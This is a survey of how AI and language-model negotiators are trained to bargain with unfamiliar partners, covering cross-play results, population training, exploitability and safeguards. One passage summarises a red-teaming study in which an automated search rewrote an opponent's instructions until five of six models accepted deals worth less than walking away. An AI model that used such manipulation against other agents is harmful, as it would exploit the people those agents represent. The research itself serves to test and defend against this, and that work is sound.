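A selfish learner did much better with people after training with a selfish partner. That partner often refused bad deals, which left the learner with nothing and gave it a reason to compromise. Training with a fair partner had the opposite effect, probably because that partner conceded too easily. For agents with the fair reward, the choice of partner made little difference, as they already had a reason to leave something for the other side.

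Most of the improvement came from fewer failed negotiations. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, joint points rose only from 12.82 to 13.39. If the selfish learner's deals had stayed the same and only its failure rate had fallen to the level it reached after training with the selfish partner, joint points would have risen from 10.28 to about 11.6, roughly 70% of the whole gain. The agent also took slightly less from each deal, 6.54 points instead of 6.96, but closed more deals. Its overall score rose by only 0.32 points, while the people's rose by 1.48. The differences between the six agents' own scores weren't statistically significant.

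These results bear on how to choose a population, although every agent here had only one training partner. Ten imitation models trained with different seeds would probably all be too agreeable, and a selfish agent that practised with them would learn to be greedy. The population needs some members who are willing to walk away. But these experiments don't test whether an agent would learn to be firm with some partners and flexible with others. Chawla and colleagues tried to train one agent with a variety of partner personalities, and found the training unstable. They suggest that the dialogues, which average fewer than seven turns, may be too short to reveal what kind of partner the agent has.

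The joint points in this study measure the surplus that people and agents created together, but the study had no games between people as a benchmark for recovered surplus. Chawla and colleagues also paired the six agents with each other and with copies of themselves. These pairings don't test how the agents would do with unfamiliar partners, because all six started from the same imitation model and four had trained against one of the others.

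### How much evidence is direct

Only the study by Li and colleagues provides enough data to calculate recovered surplus for agents that trained separately, and it doesn't isolate the effect of training against a population. Li and Wellman's comparison comes closer to isolating that effect, but they report only proxies for recovered surplus.

No known study trains partners for diversity in a game about dividing a surplus, trains an agent with them, and reports how much surplus the agent recovers with partners it hasn't trained with. *ConventionPlay* and work by Zhang and colleagues, both published in late 2026, study partner diversity, but in games where the players share a score. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* has players with conflicting interests and a varied pool of partners, but they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which doesn't involve dividing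 a surplus.

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained small language models on Deal or No Deal, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The second stage cut failed negotiations from 4.5% to 0.5%. This result compares two stages of training, not training against a single partner with training against a population.

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) compared self-play with cross-play, using existing language models in a negotiation over shared resources. When the players' interests conflicted, every mixed pair achieved higher joint efficiency than the stronger of its two models did with a copy of itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, for instance, reached 79.8% together. The advantage narrowed as the players' interests became more compatible, and weaker models began to hold back stronger ones. These results suggest that an unfamiliar partner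 doesn't always make language models negotiate worse, but the experiment didn't test population training.

In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) make the nearest attempt at a diversity objective for bargaining. They wanted to train incompatible partners without producing saboteurs, and found that existing safeguards could fail. In one Overcooked kitchen, agents trained with CoMeDi, which uses mixed play to discourage sabotage, scored 220 with their own partners and 2 with others because they stood in front of the plates to stop anyone else from finishing a dish.

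The method requires every partner's policy to be a best response to at least one possible policy. Each partner trains only to maximise its own reward, alongside a helper agent called a manipulator. The manipulators adjust their play so that the partners learn different conventions, and the developers discard the manipulators after training. In the same kitchen, the new method scored 240 with both familiar and unfamiliar partners, which suggests that the kitchen allowed few incompatible conventions.

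Lauffer and colleagues also tried the method in a small game with conflicting interests. The table gives player one's payoff first.

| | Player two chooses C | Player two chooses D | Player two chooses E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player one chooses A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| **Player one chooses B** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | −1, −1 |

The best outcomes are A with C, which favours player one, and B with D, which favours player two. Option E hurts both players whatever player one does. A standard objective that rewards low cross-play scores produced one pair that reached a good outcome and another that used E as sabotage. The new method found both good outcomes. Mixed pairs from those two conventions would earn 0 or 2 points in total, depending on the seating, compared with 5 for a matched pair. If failing to reach a deal is worth zero, the average recovered surplus is 20%, so the two conventions would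 make useful training partners. But Lauffer and colleagues didn't train an agent with them, and their larger experiments were all cooperative.

The method might also be less effective against sabotage in the demand game. It rules out E because E is never a best response, but demanding all 10 points is a best response to a partner who also demands 10. The earlier saboteurs, who split evenly when their cards match and otherwise demand 10, are best responses to each other, so the method wouldn't exclude them.

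## Training language-model negotiators for unfamiliar opponents

A language model learns something about bargaining from human writing, so its developers don't have to start negotiation training from random play. They usually train an existing model further with reinforcement learning, using another language model as its partner. The partner might be another company's model, a saved checkpoint from an earlier training run, or a model prompted to adopt a persona, such as a stubborn seller. Liu and colleagues instead left the model unchanged and had it simulate its opponent during the negotiation.

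The reward can come directly from the deal. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), the two sides send binding offers separately from their ordinary messages. A program can then compare the agreed price with each side's private limit, without guessing whether a price mentioned in conversation was an offer or a remark about the market.

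Several of the 2026 studies use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which in price bargaining works roughly like this:

```
repeat:
    draw a batch of products, each with a private budget and cost
    for each product:
        play several negotiations against a frozen partner
        compute a reward from each final price
        compare each reward with the average for that product
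        make the replies in above-average negotiations more likely
    update the agent; leave the partner unchanged
```

As in the earlier price game, a better price increases an agent's share of the surplus without adding to the total. So if each product counts equally, the percentage of possible deals a pair closes equals the percentage of the available surplus it creates.

### A buyer trained against one seller

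A different team, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a version of the Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to buy Amazon products. The seller was a frozen copy of the same model, and each side could send six messages. For a completed deal, the buyer's reward was

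(budget − price) ÷ |budget − seller's cost|

The buyer received a reward of 0 if there was no deal and −1 if it offered more than its budget or broke the required format. For some products, the cost was higher than the budget. Any deal on these products earned a negative reward because the formula divides by the absolute value of the gap between the two, so the buyer did best to walk away.

One test product was a cologne listed at $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24, which left a joint surplus of $32.76 to divide. Before training, the buyer opened at $50 and ended up paying $56, so the seller got the whole surplus. After training, the buyer opened at $10 and paid $30, which gave it 79% of the surplus.

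The buyer first learned to make lower and lower opening offers, until the seller kept walking away. It then became more moderate, and later returned to low openings while still closing about 90% of deals. Liu and colleagues attribute this last stage to better persuasion. But the buyer practised with only one seller, so it may also have learned how much that seller would tolerate.

The table shows the buyer's results with the seller it trained against and with one it had not faced in training, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was among the most capable models available. The bargained ratio is the buyer's average share of the surplus in the deals that closed. Comparing the two sets of results gives some idea of how much of what the buyer learned carried over to an unfamiliar seller.

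| Buyer | Deals with training seller | Bargained ratio | Deals with GPT-5.4 as seller | Bargained ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3 before training** | 73.4% | 0.239 | 60.5% | 0.039 |
| **Qwen3 after training** | 92.0% | 0.839 | 75.0% | 0.408 |
| **GPT-5.4** | 91.8% | 0.438 | 91.4% | 0.182 |

With both sellers, training increased the number of deals as well as the buyer's share, so it raised joint surplus compared with the untrained model. With the training seller, the trained buyer closed almost as many deals as GPT-5.4 did as the buyer, and gained only by taking more from each. With the unfamiliar seller, the trained buyer took more than twice as large a share as GPT-5.4 but failed to close a quarter of its deals, compared with about 9% for GPT-5.4. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain those failures, since DeepSeek-V3.1, which was also unfamiliar with that seller, closed 92.6% of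 its deals.

The paper gives 0.408 as both the bargained ratio and the average reward. These should differ, because the reward counts failed negotiations as zero and the ratio leaves them out. If 0.408 is the ratio, the trained buyer got about 31% of the available surplus and the seller 44%. If it is the average reward, the buyer got about 41% and the seller 34%. With GPT-5.4 on both sides, the buyer got 17% or 18% and the seller about 74%. On either reading, the seller lost more from facing the trained buyer than the buyer gained.

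Liu and colleagues also tested the buyer with sellers prompted to beg, insult or refuse to budge, none of which had appeared in training. Against the begging seller, the trained buyer closed 76.6% of deals with a ratio of 0.699, while GPT-5.4 as the buyer closed 89.3% with a ratio of 0.419. The trained buyer lost nearly as many deals when the seller was given a short instruction to plead for a better price as when the seller was replaced with GPT-5.4.

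### Holding out and closing deals

Bergemann and colleagues trained smaller Qwen3 models in two stages. The models first learned to imitate negotiations generated by self-play, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning against one fixed frontier model then restored the number of deals but reversed some of the gain in share. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to a reward that didn't distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a loss. They recommend explicitly penalizing deals that violate a private limit and training against more diverse opponents.

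A negotiator can get a large share and still have a high deal rate. In a tournament of 15,000 negotiations between five frontier models, the model with the largest share also closed the most deals. When selling, it opened far above its cost and then made measured concessions. The model that conceded most readily had the smallest share and the lowest deal rate as a buyer. This is a correlation across five models, so it doesn't prove that conceding more slowly would have helped the weakest one.

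Developers can also reward an agent for keeping its client's secrets. In *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a frozen language model reads the agent's reply and tries to reconstruct private facts, such as a buyer's budget, to measure leakage. A second model scores how well the reply served the client, and the reward is that score minus half the leakage score. In two 8-billion-parameter models, training reduced leakage per reply by 31 to 44 percentage points.

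Discretion protects the client's share when price is the only issue, but it could reduce joint surplus when there are several items to divide. In the earlier example, Ann and Ben both gain if she learns that he values the book and doesn't want the balls. An agent trained to reveal as little as possible might miss the efficient trade. *Loyal Agents* doesn't test this, because its rewards come from judgements about replies instead of completed deals.

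### Why checkpoints from one run are a weak test

In a follow-up to the buyer study, *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a seller to negotiate with three buyers at once. The seller had seven messages to divide among them, so it couldn't bargain at length with all three. The buyers were frozen copies of the buyer from the first study, saved after 60 rounds of training.

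Joint surplus now depends on who gets the item as well as on whether it sells. In one test case, a stroller accessory cost the seller $18.75, and the buyers had budgets of $38.37, $25.83 and $17.64. Selling to the first buyer would create $19.62 of surplus, while selling to the second would create only $7.08. The third buyer's budget was below the seller's cost.

With its training buyers, the seller closed 82.8% of deals and sold to the highest-budget buyer in 99.5% of them. GPT-5.1 closed 68.0% and sold to the highest-budget buyer in 38.2% of them. The trained seller therefore took a larger share and clearly increased joint surplus by selling more items to the buyers who valued them most.

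Liu and colleagues then made the market less familiar. The new version had five buyers, nine messages, a different spread of budgets and no restrictions on opening offers. They drew each buyer at random from checkpoints saved at rounds 50, 60 and 70 of the original buyer's training.

| Seller | Deals | Seller's surplus ratio in closed deals | Closed deals that went to the best buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
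| **Trained seller** | 70.7% | 0.770 | 70.7% |
| **GPT-5.1** | 95.1% | 0.421 | 46.5% |

This ratio is the seller's profit divided by the gap between its cost and the list price, so it isn't a share of the joint surplus. The trained seller sold to the best buyer in 50% of all markets and to another buyer in 21%, while GPT-5.1 sold to the best buyer in 44% and to another buyer in 51%.

If the item cost the seller half its list price, a sale to the best buyer in this test would create an average surplus of roughly 53% of the list price, and a sale to the second-best buyer roughly 40%. If every sale that didn't go to the best buyer went to the second best, and failures were no more common when budgets were low, the average surplus per market would be roughly 35% of the list price with the trained seller and 44% with GPT-5.1. The trained seller would then have made more money for itself than GPT-5.1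 did, but created less surplus for the market as a whole.

The pool of three checkpoints adds little variety. Each buyer has a one-in-three chance of being the exact partner the seller trained with, so 87% of five-buyer markets contain at least one copy of that partner. The remaining buyers come from ten rounds earlier or later in the same run. All three checkpoints started as the same model, trained with the same seller and received the same reward. If that run trained the buyer to bargain for four fifths of the surplus, all three would probably bargain for about that much.

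Fictitious co-play also uses checkpoints, but it takes them from many runs and from every stage of training, so its partners differ in both convention and skill. Three late checkpoints from one run differ little in either. Buyers trained with other seeds, other sellers or another standard of fairness would be a better test. Changing only the buyers would also help, since this test changed the budgets, the opening offers and the size of the market at the same time.

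### When self-play stops teaching

Self-play can also stall before an agent learns to bargain well. In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained language models by self-play on three games, two of which involve bargaining. In Negotiation, players with private values trade five kinds of resource, and whoever finishes with the more valuable stock wins. In Two Dollar, they divide a fixed sum under hidden constraints, and the player with the larger payoff wins. A win earns 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Running out of turns counts as a draw.

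This scoring turns bargaining into a contest. Suppose two players start with equal scores, and a trade would give the first 10 points and the second 12. Although both would gain points, the first player would lose by accepting the trade and would do better to let time run out. A rising win rate in these games is therefore not evidence that joint surplus is rising.

In Negotiation, ordinary self-play seemed to be working, because the training reward rose and the games became longer. But the win rate against a fixed outside model, a small version of Gemini 2.0, fell. Wang and colleagues traced the problem to self-play games that nearly all ended the same way. They measured the variety of results by

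−(1 ÷ log 3) × Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the proportions p of wins, draws and losses. The measure is 1 when the three are equally common and 0 when every game ends alike. In ordinary self-play it dropped close to 0 early on.

Reinforcement learning needs some variation in results. The algorithm subtracts an average of recent rewards from each new reward, then makes the agent's choices more likely if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative. If every game is a draw, the reward and the average are both 0, so the difference is 0 and the agent stops learning.

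The repair, called DEPT, keeps a fast and a slow running average of the reward. When the two are close and results have become uniform, it changes what the algorithm subtracts from the reward. For the most common result, it subtracts something close to the highest value the fast average has reached. For rarer results, it subtracts something close to the lowest. Suppose those values are 0.4 and −0.4 and nearly every game is a draw. A draw now scores about −0.4 instead of 0, which pushes the agent to try something else, and a rare win scores about 1.4 instead of 1.

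In Negotiation, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with DEPT won 32.35% of its games against three outside models, compared with 20.73% for the best earlier method. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 31.88% and 17.30%. Most of the smaller model's gain came against two lightweight Gemini models. It won 17.84% of its games against GPT-5.1, only slightly more than the best earlier method's 15.23%. The advantage also shrank in a harder version of the game that was not part of training, where the smaller model won 15.36% and the best earlier method won 14.52%.

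DEPT makes an agent's results more varied, but the agent still trains only with itself. It may find new ways to win without meeting a partner who expects a different division.

### Learning from a pool of opponents

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, come closer to population training. Their language model plays three games in a row against an opponent drawn from a pool, without being told which opponent it has. After each game, it writes notes on what went wrong and can consult them in the next. Its reward for each game is the improvement over the previous one, and apart from discounting, these improvements add up to the score in the last game:

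R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃

The agent can therefore use the first two games to experiment. That makes sense for practice games, but in a series of real negotiations each failed experiment would leave both sides without a deal.

*MAGE* also compares each result with other results against the same opponent, which would be useful in bargaining. Suppose an agent demands 3 or 7 points at random, and half its partners demand 7 and half demand 3. It averages 3.25 points overall, but only 1.5 against partners who demand 7. The best it can get from those partners is 3 points, which is below the overall average but twice its average against them. An agent trained with the overall average would still tend toward the right answer, but the learning signal would be noisier.

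The experiments used tic-tac-toe and a three-card version of poker, both zero-sum. The tic-tac-toe pool contained a random player, one with favourite patterns and one that searched ahead. In the third game, the agent succeeded against a searching opponent 67.2% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the best earlier method. It also drew every game against an opponent that searched ten times as much, which was new to the agent but of a familiar type. A bargaining test would need partners with new ideas about how to split what is at stake, and a score that included their gains as well as the agent's.

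### Competing with other negotiators

In many markets, an agent also has to compete with others for a partner. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026, dated November 13) studied this in a simulated freight market, where shippers hired carriers to truck their goods. Every shipper negotiated a price with every carrier at the same time, and a standard matching procedure then used the agreed prices to pair them. A carrier could reach a deal with a shipper and still lose the job to a cheaper rival.

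Nine negotiating programs took both roles. They included programs that used hand-written rules or search, one that imitated another's offers, and two policies trained by reinforcement learning. Both policies were small neural networks, not language models. The first, RL, trained in one-to-one negotiations without rivals. The second, RL2, trained alongside one or two rivals and lost reward if the shipper chose one of them.

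RL had trained against five partner programs, one in each practice negotiation, but it learned nothing from that variety about losing a customer to another carrier. The table shows how often carriers won a job and their average margin over the route's reference price, counting lost jobs as zero.

| Carrier | Equal numbers | Carriers scarce | Shippers scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RL** | 62%, $90 | 84%, $142 | 16%, $41 |
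| **RL2** | 92%, $29 | 93%, $36 | 92%, $36 |
| **Simplest set of rules** | 93%, −$46 | 93%, −$19 | 94%, −$62 |

When there were too few shippers, RL's match rate fell to 16%. But it earned about $255 from each job it got, against roughly $40 for RL2, so its average margin was still slightly higher, though the difference is well within the margin of error. Practice with rivals may not explain RL2's steady match rate, since agents following the simplest rules matched just as reliably without any training, by charging too little.

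RL2 did worst as a shipper. Its match rate in that role was between 81% and 84%, and it earned significantly less than all eight rivals in two of the three conditions. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues traced this to a mismatch between training and use. One of the policy's inputs describes how its other negotiations are going. RL2 had only one negotiation in training, so this input never changed, and the software held it at the same value in the tournament, even though RL2 then had several negotiations. RL2 therefore never learned to hold out when it had good alternatives. In one round the team examined, it opened by offering about 94% of the most it could pay, and the carriers accepted at once. The explanation is plausible, but nobody retrained the policy with a working input to confirm it.

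RL's collapse is also weak evidence about joint surplus. Adding a shipper's profit to a carrier's margin cancels out the price, so the total depends on which shippers find a carrier. With seven shippers and nine carriers, at least two carriers must go without a job however well they negotiate. Shippers found a carrier about 86% of the time in that market, compared with 82% when there were equal numbers of each, so most of the jobs RL lost evidently went to other carriers.

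The team also entered nine untrained language models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. The models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest programs and won none. The best of them, Llama 3.3, earned the highest average profit of any shipper in its part of the tournament, though not by a significant margin. Another matched only 2.5% of the time because it ran too slowly on the team's computer to answer within 90 seconds. All nine were openly available models from 2024 or early 2025, so the results are a poor guide to current models.

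### The Concordia contest

Most of these tests reward an agent for what it gets for itself. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest that aimed to reward mutual gains. The contest used Concordia, a text-based simulation in which a language model acts as game master and decides what happens after each player's move. The five settings included haggling, a labour dispute and friends choosing a pub.

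The organisers supplied the language model, and contestants wrote only the code around it, for example to store memories or do calculations. Contestants could test their agents on public scenarios, but the final ranking used new scenarios with unfamiliar co-players. These co-players followed common patterns of human behaviour, such as stubbornness, naive generosity, or cooperating only with those who cooperate. The top five agents then played one another.

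Each agent played two kinds of games. In "resident" games, copies of the agent made up the majority, which tested whether they kept cooperating with a few outsiders present. In "visitor" games, a single copy joined a group that already had its own way of behaving. The visitor games are closer to bargaining under unfamiliar conventions, because the newcomer has to work out what the others expect and decide whether to go along with it.

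Some agents negotiated with moderate success but struggled in settings that required persuading others or enforcing norms. These failures are hard to attribute to unfamiliar partners because the scenarios were also new. The final round between separately designed agents resembles cross-play, but sharing a language model may have led those agents to judge similar deals reasonable. Nobody trained the model's weights, so the contest can be used to test population-trained negotiators, but it does not show whether population training would improve them.

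## What accommodating a partner costs, and how to limit it

An agent that infers what its partner expects and goes along with it can reach a deal with almost anyone, but it concedes the most to partners who demand the most. Adaptive agents proved easy to extort in the prisoner's dilemma. In bargaining, a partner can exploit such an agent simply by demanding 7 and refusing to move.

### Agents with several standards of fairness

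Stastny and colleagues trained each agent with a standard of fairness, expressed as a welfare function that scores an outcome for both players together. One function added up the players' rewards, and another subtracted a penalty for inequality from that sum. Each agent learned a cooperative policy that maximised its welfare function and a punishment policy that minimised its partner's reward. It switched to punishment when the partner stopped cooperating.

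These agents did well with strangers in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in Coin Game, where two players on a grid can take each other's coins or leave them alone. Both games have one obvious form of cooperation. In the bargaining version of Coin Game, the players must step on a cooperation coin together to collect it, and it is worth more to one of them. Only the player of the matching colour can collect the other type of coin, the disagreement coin. The pair earns the most in total by always taking the cooperation coin, but under a standard based on equality, the worse-off player may sometimes take a disagreement coin as well. An agent trained to maximise the pair's total points may treat this as cheating and punish it.

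To prevent such misunderstandings, Stastny and colleagues gave some agents a set of welfare functions. If the partner seems to follow a different standard, these flexible agents pick again at random from their set, and they punish only behaviour they still consider cheating. The table gives cross-play scores in the bargaining version of Coin Game. A score of 1 is the best possible result under at least one of the two standards.

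| One player's standard | Other player: total points | Other player: equality | Other player: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total points** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Equality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the players held the two different standards, they scored only 0.12 in one seating but 0.92 in the other. This is probably because only the worse-off player has a claim to extra coins, so there is nothing to punish if that player cares only about the total. In the low-scoring seating, making one player flexible raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player. In the simpler game with options of 4 and 1 or 2 and 2, agents failed to coordinate only when their sets of standards did not overlap.

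But a flexible agent follows its partner's standard whenever the partner has only one. Suppose both players in the simpler game are flexible and settle on each option half the time, so player one averages 3 points and player two averages 1.5. Player two can raise its average to 2 by refusing to consider total points, and player one can raise its average to 4 by refusing to consider equality, but if both refuse, they get nothing.

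Stastny and colleagues argue that adding a standard to an agent's set leaves neither player worse off. This is true when the partner has one fixed standard, but when the partner is flexible, player one loses a point on average by becoming flexible too.

### Robustness against exploitability

The same paper gives a general argument that agents can't avoid this problem. Suppose player one comes from a run that settled on 7 points for player one and 3 for player two, player two comes from a run that settled on 5 each, and both conventions are equilibria. If player one could get more than 5 points from this partner, then 5 each wouldn't have been an equilibrium, because player two's own training partner could have gained by making the same demand. By the same reasoning, player two can't get more than 3, so together they get at most 8 of the 10 points.

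An agent can exceed this limit by accommodating its partner. If player two gives way to the demand for 7, the pair recovers all 10 points, but any player one that usually splits evenly with this agent would now do better to demand 7. Stastny and colleagues describe this trade-off between robustness and exploitability. A policy that cooperates with more kinds of partner than the limit allows gives some of them a reason to exploit it.

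The limit is an upper bound, and unexploitable agents can do much worse. In the game with options of 4 and 1 or 2 and 2, suppose each player responds to any departure from its own standard by punishing the other player forever. Player one punishes by always choosing the first option, which limits player two to 1 point. Player two punishes by always choosing the second, which limits player one to 2. Once both are punishing, their choices don't match, so both get nothing for the rest of the game.

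Accommodation can also hurt an agent when the partner isn't especially stubborn. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, language models negotiated ten terms of a car sale, and some received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. When only the seller had this list, the buyer's average result rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044, on a scale from 0 for walking away to 1 for an ideal deal. The seller's loss could be chance, but the seller clearly didn't benefit from the list. Sellers tended to offer what they thought the buyer wanted without asking for much in return. When the models had to name something they wanted in exchange for each concession, informed pairs more often failed to reach a deal (20% of the time instead of 13%), and the deals they did reach were no more efficient.

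### When insisting pays

The incentive to insist depends on how many others are doing it. Suppose flexible agents split 5 and 5 with each other but accept 3 from an agent that always demands 7, and two agents that both demand 7 get nothing. If a share p of the population insists, the average payoffs are

flexible agent: 5(1 − p) + 3p = 5 − 2p

insistent agent: 7(1 − p)

When nobody else insists, an insistent agent earns 7 points and a flexible one earns 5. When 40% of agents insist, both kinds average 4.2 points. If companies keep switching to whichever kind of agent earns more, the population will move toward this mixture. At that point, two insistent agents meet in 16% of negotiations and fail to agree, so the average joint surplus is 8.4 of the 10 points.

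Measuring recovered surplus wouldn't reveal any problem with the flexible agents, since they reach a deal with everyone. Bargaining fails only when two insistent agents meet, and insistent agents exist because the flexible ones make insisting profitable.

The result is worse if the flexible agents will accept even less. In general, insisting on x points benefits an agent until the share of the population doing so reaches (x − 5) ÷ 5.

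| Insistent agents demand | Share that insist | Failed negotiations | Average joint points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **6** | 20% | 4% | 9.6 |
| **7** | 40% | 16% | 8.4 |
| **8** | 60% | 36% | 6.4 |
| **9** | 80% | 64% | 3.6 |

An agent that demands 9 also earns more from flexible agents than one that demands 7, so nothing keeps the demands moderate unless the flexible agents start refusing some of them.

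Having some stubborn agents in a population can help. *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1997) models a population of obstinate bargainers, whose demands don't depend on the opponent, and sophisticated bargainers, who adapt to what they expect the opponent to do. When everyone knows how much there is to divide, evolution favours obstinate bargainers who insist on at least half, and the outcome is an equal split.

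The numbers above suggest why this can be stable. Suppose everyone is either flexible or always demands 5, so everyone earns 5. A newcomer that demands 7 gets a deal only with flexible agents, so it earns more than the others only if more than 5/7 of the population, or about 71%, is flexible. The agents that insist on half therefore protect the flexible ones. Ellingsen found that sophisticated behaviour appears when the environment is noisy enough. Private values create this kind of uncertainty in Deal or No Deal, so flexible agents might survive there and remain a target for agents that demand more than half.

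### Reputations for stubbornness

The flexible agents discussed so far knew which partners would never give way. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models bargaining in which neither player knows this about the other. Each player has some chance of being obstinate, which means always demanding a particular share and rejecting anything less. Other players are strategic and can pretend to be obstinate. When both sides can make offers frequently, bargaining becomes a war of attrition in which each side holds to its opening demand and hopes the other will concede first.

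Suppose both players have demanded 7 of the 10 points. By conceding, a player gets 3, while by waiting it might get 7, although any deal loses value in the meantime. In equilibrium, each player concedes at a rate that makes the other indifferent between waiting and giving in:

rate of conceding = rate at which deals lose value × (3 ÷ 4)

A player gets 3 points by conceding now and 4 more if its opponent concedes first. If deals lose about 10% of their value per round, each player has roughly a 7.5% chance of conceding in any round. The longer a player holds out, the more likely it is to be obstinate. If each had a 10% chance of being obstinate at the start, all the strategic players will have conceded after about 31 rounds. A strategic player averages only 3 points, the same as if it had conceded at once, because the losses from delay cancel the gains from waiting.

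A reputation for stubbornness is valuable even if undeserved. If player one's chance of being obstinate were 20% and player two's were still 10%, player two would concede immediately half the time. A strategic player one could then expect 5 points instead of 3.

When an agent holds a belief about which of its training partners a stranger resembles, the probability it initially gives to stubborn partners acts as the stranger's reputation for stubbornness. A strategic stranger can therefore gain by imitating a stubborn partner.

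In Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer's *Bargaining and reputation*, people who bargained in a laboratory version of the model with obstinate types imitated those types. Abreu and Gul find that if real obstinacy is very rare and players can imitate a wide range of demands, the delay and waste disappear, and equally patient players get equal shares. Demanding less puts a player in a stronger position, so players do better by imitating obstinate types who make moderate demands.

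### Accepting an unfair demand some of the time

An agent can make it unprofitable for a partner to insist on an unfair deal without refusing every such deal. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposes accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have done under a fair one. If a partner won't change its demand, the agent can apply this principle by accepting the demand with some probability q. For a demand of 7, the partner then earns 7q on average, which is less than the 5 it would get from an even split as long as q is below 5/7. The table gives the upper limit on q for several demands.

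| Partner's demand | Accept with a probability below | Agent's average points | Surplus recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **6** | 83% | 3.3 | 83% |
| **7** | 71% | 2.1 | 71% |
| **8** | 63% | 1.3 | 63% |
| **9** | 56% | 0.6 | 56% |

Full accommodation would have recovered all the surplus from each of these partners. Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on whether the partners can change. Suppose 40% of the population demands 7 and the rest are flexible.

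| Flexible agents' response to a demand for 7 | Flexible agent's points | Insistent agent's points | Surplus recovered across the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always accept** | 4.20 | 4.20 | 84% |
| **Accept 70% of the time** | 3.84 | 2.94 | 70% |
| **Always refuse** | 3.00 | 0 | 36% |

If the insistent agents never change, both forms of resistance only make things worse. But if their developers switch to whatever earns more, both forms eventually eliminate insisting, and the population recovers the full surplus. Until then, accepting 70% of the time loses much less surplus.

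The partner, or whoever trains it, must therefore be able to notice how its demands affect its average earnings. If the agent accepts 70% of demands for 7, the partner averages 4.9 points instead of 5, and it would need roughly 4,000 negotiations before this difference was twice its standard error. If the agent accepted only half of these demands, the partner would average 3.5 points and would need about 22 negotiations, but the pair would recover only 50% of the surplus while the partner was learning.

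The safeguard also depends on other agents. If 30% of the population always accepts a demand for 7, the rest must accept it less than 59% of the time to make it unprofitable. If more than 71% always accept, the demand is profitable even if everyone else always refuses. A commenter on the 2013 post raised a similar worry, that a few exploitable agents could give everyone else a reason to distort their idea of fairness.

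The rule also penalises honest disagreement, because it requires the agent to decide what is fair. Suppose player one thinks a fair split is 7 points for itself and 3 for player two, player two thinks 5 each is fair, and both follow the rule. If player one proposes its split, player two accepts less than 71% of the time. If player two proposes its split, player one accepts less than 60% of the time, because it considers 3 points a fair share for player two. This is still far better than both agents insisting on their own split and getting nothing.

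Another reply to the post suggested giving each player what the other considers fair, which here is 5 points for player one and 3 for player two. This recovers 80% of the surplus, the maximum under the argument about equilibria. The objection was that each player's payoff would no longer depend on its own stated standard, so a player could reduce the other's payoff without reducing its own. The players would also have to agree to leave 2 points unclaimed.

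### A minimum share

A simpler safeguard is to refuse any deal below a fixed share. The least demanding version is to refuse only deals that are worse than walking away. Even this rule is worth stating, because language models have accepted many such deals.

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, tested six models in a bargaining game with a surplus of 40 points. A search procedure repeatedly rewrote the opponent's instructions, played several negotiations with each version and kept the most profitable versions. Before the search, the opponent earned 20 to 22 points on average, about half the surplus. Afterwards it earned 39 to 65. Against five of the six models it earned more than the entire surplus, so those models lost points on average, although they could have walked away with zero.

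An agent that accommodates its partner can accept deals that pay it less than its disagreement payoff, which is what it would get with no deal. Even the worst of these deals would score as a complete success on recovered surplus. A program that rejects any deal below the disagreement payoff would protect the agent, whether or not the partner can learn.

Whether a higher minimum helps the agent depends on how partners respond. Suppose partners who demand 3, 5 and 7 out of 10 points are equally common, and the agent can tell them apart. If it accommodates all of them, it averages 5 points. If it refuses to take less than 4, it gets nothing from the partners who demand 7, so its average falls to 4 points and the pairs recover only 67% of the surplus. If those partners all reduced their demand to 6, the agent's average would rise to 5.33 and the pairs would again recover the full surplus. The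 agent gains from the higher minimum only if more than three quarters of the partners who demand 7 reduce their demand to 6.

The partner has to learn the minimum while it can still change its demand. In a one-shot game, that means learning it from earlier games or by reputation. A known minimum of 4 points would also keep insistent agents from demanding more than 6, which would reduce failed negotiations from 16% to 4%, according to the earlier table.

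### Training with partners that learn

An agent trained with frozen partners has no incentive to learn either safeguard, so developers could add partners that keep learning from the agent's behaviour. They would also have to reward the agent for its total over many games, since refusing benefits it only in later games.

Suppose a partner demands 7 of the 10 points in each game but switches to demanding 5 after four refusals. Over ten games, an agent that always accepts earns 30 points, and so does one that refuses four times and then gets 5 points in each of the other six games. Over 20 games, refusing until the partner switches earns 80 points, while always accepting earns 60. If the partner never switches, an agent that keeps refusing earns nothing.

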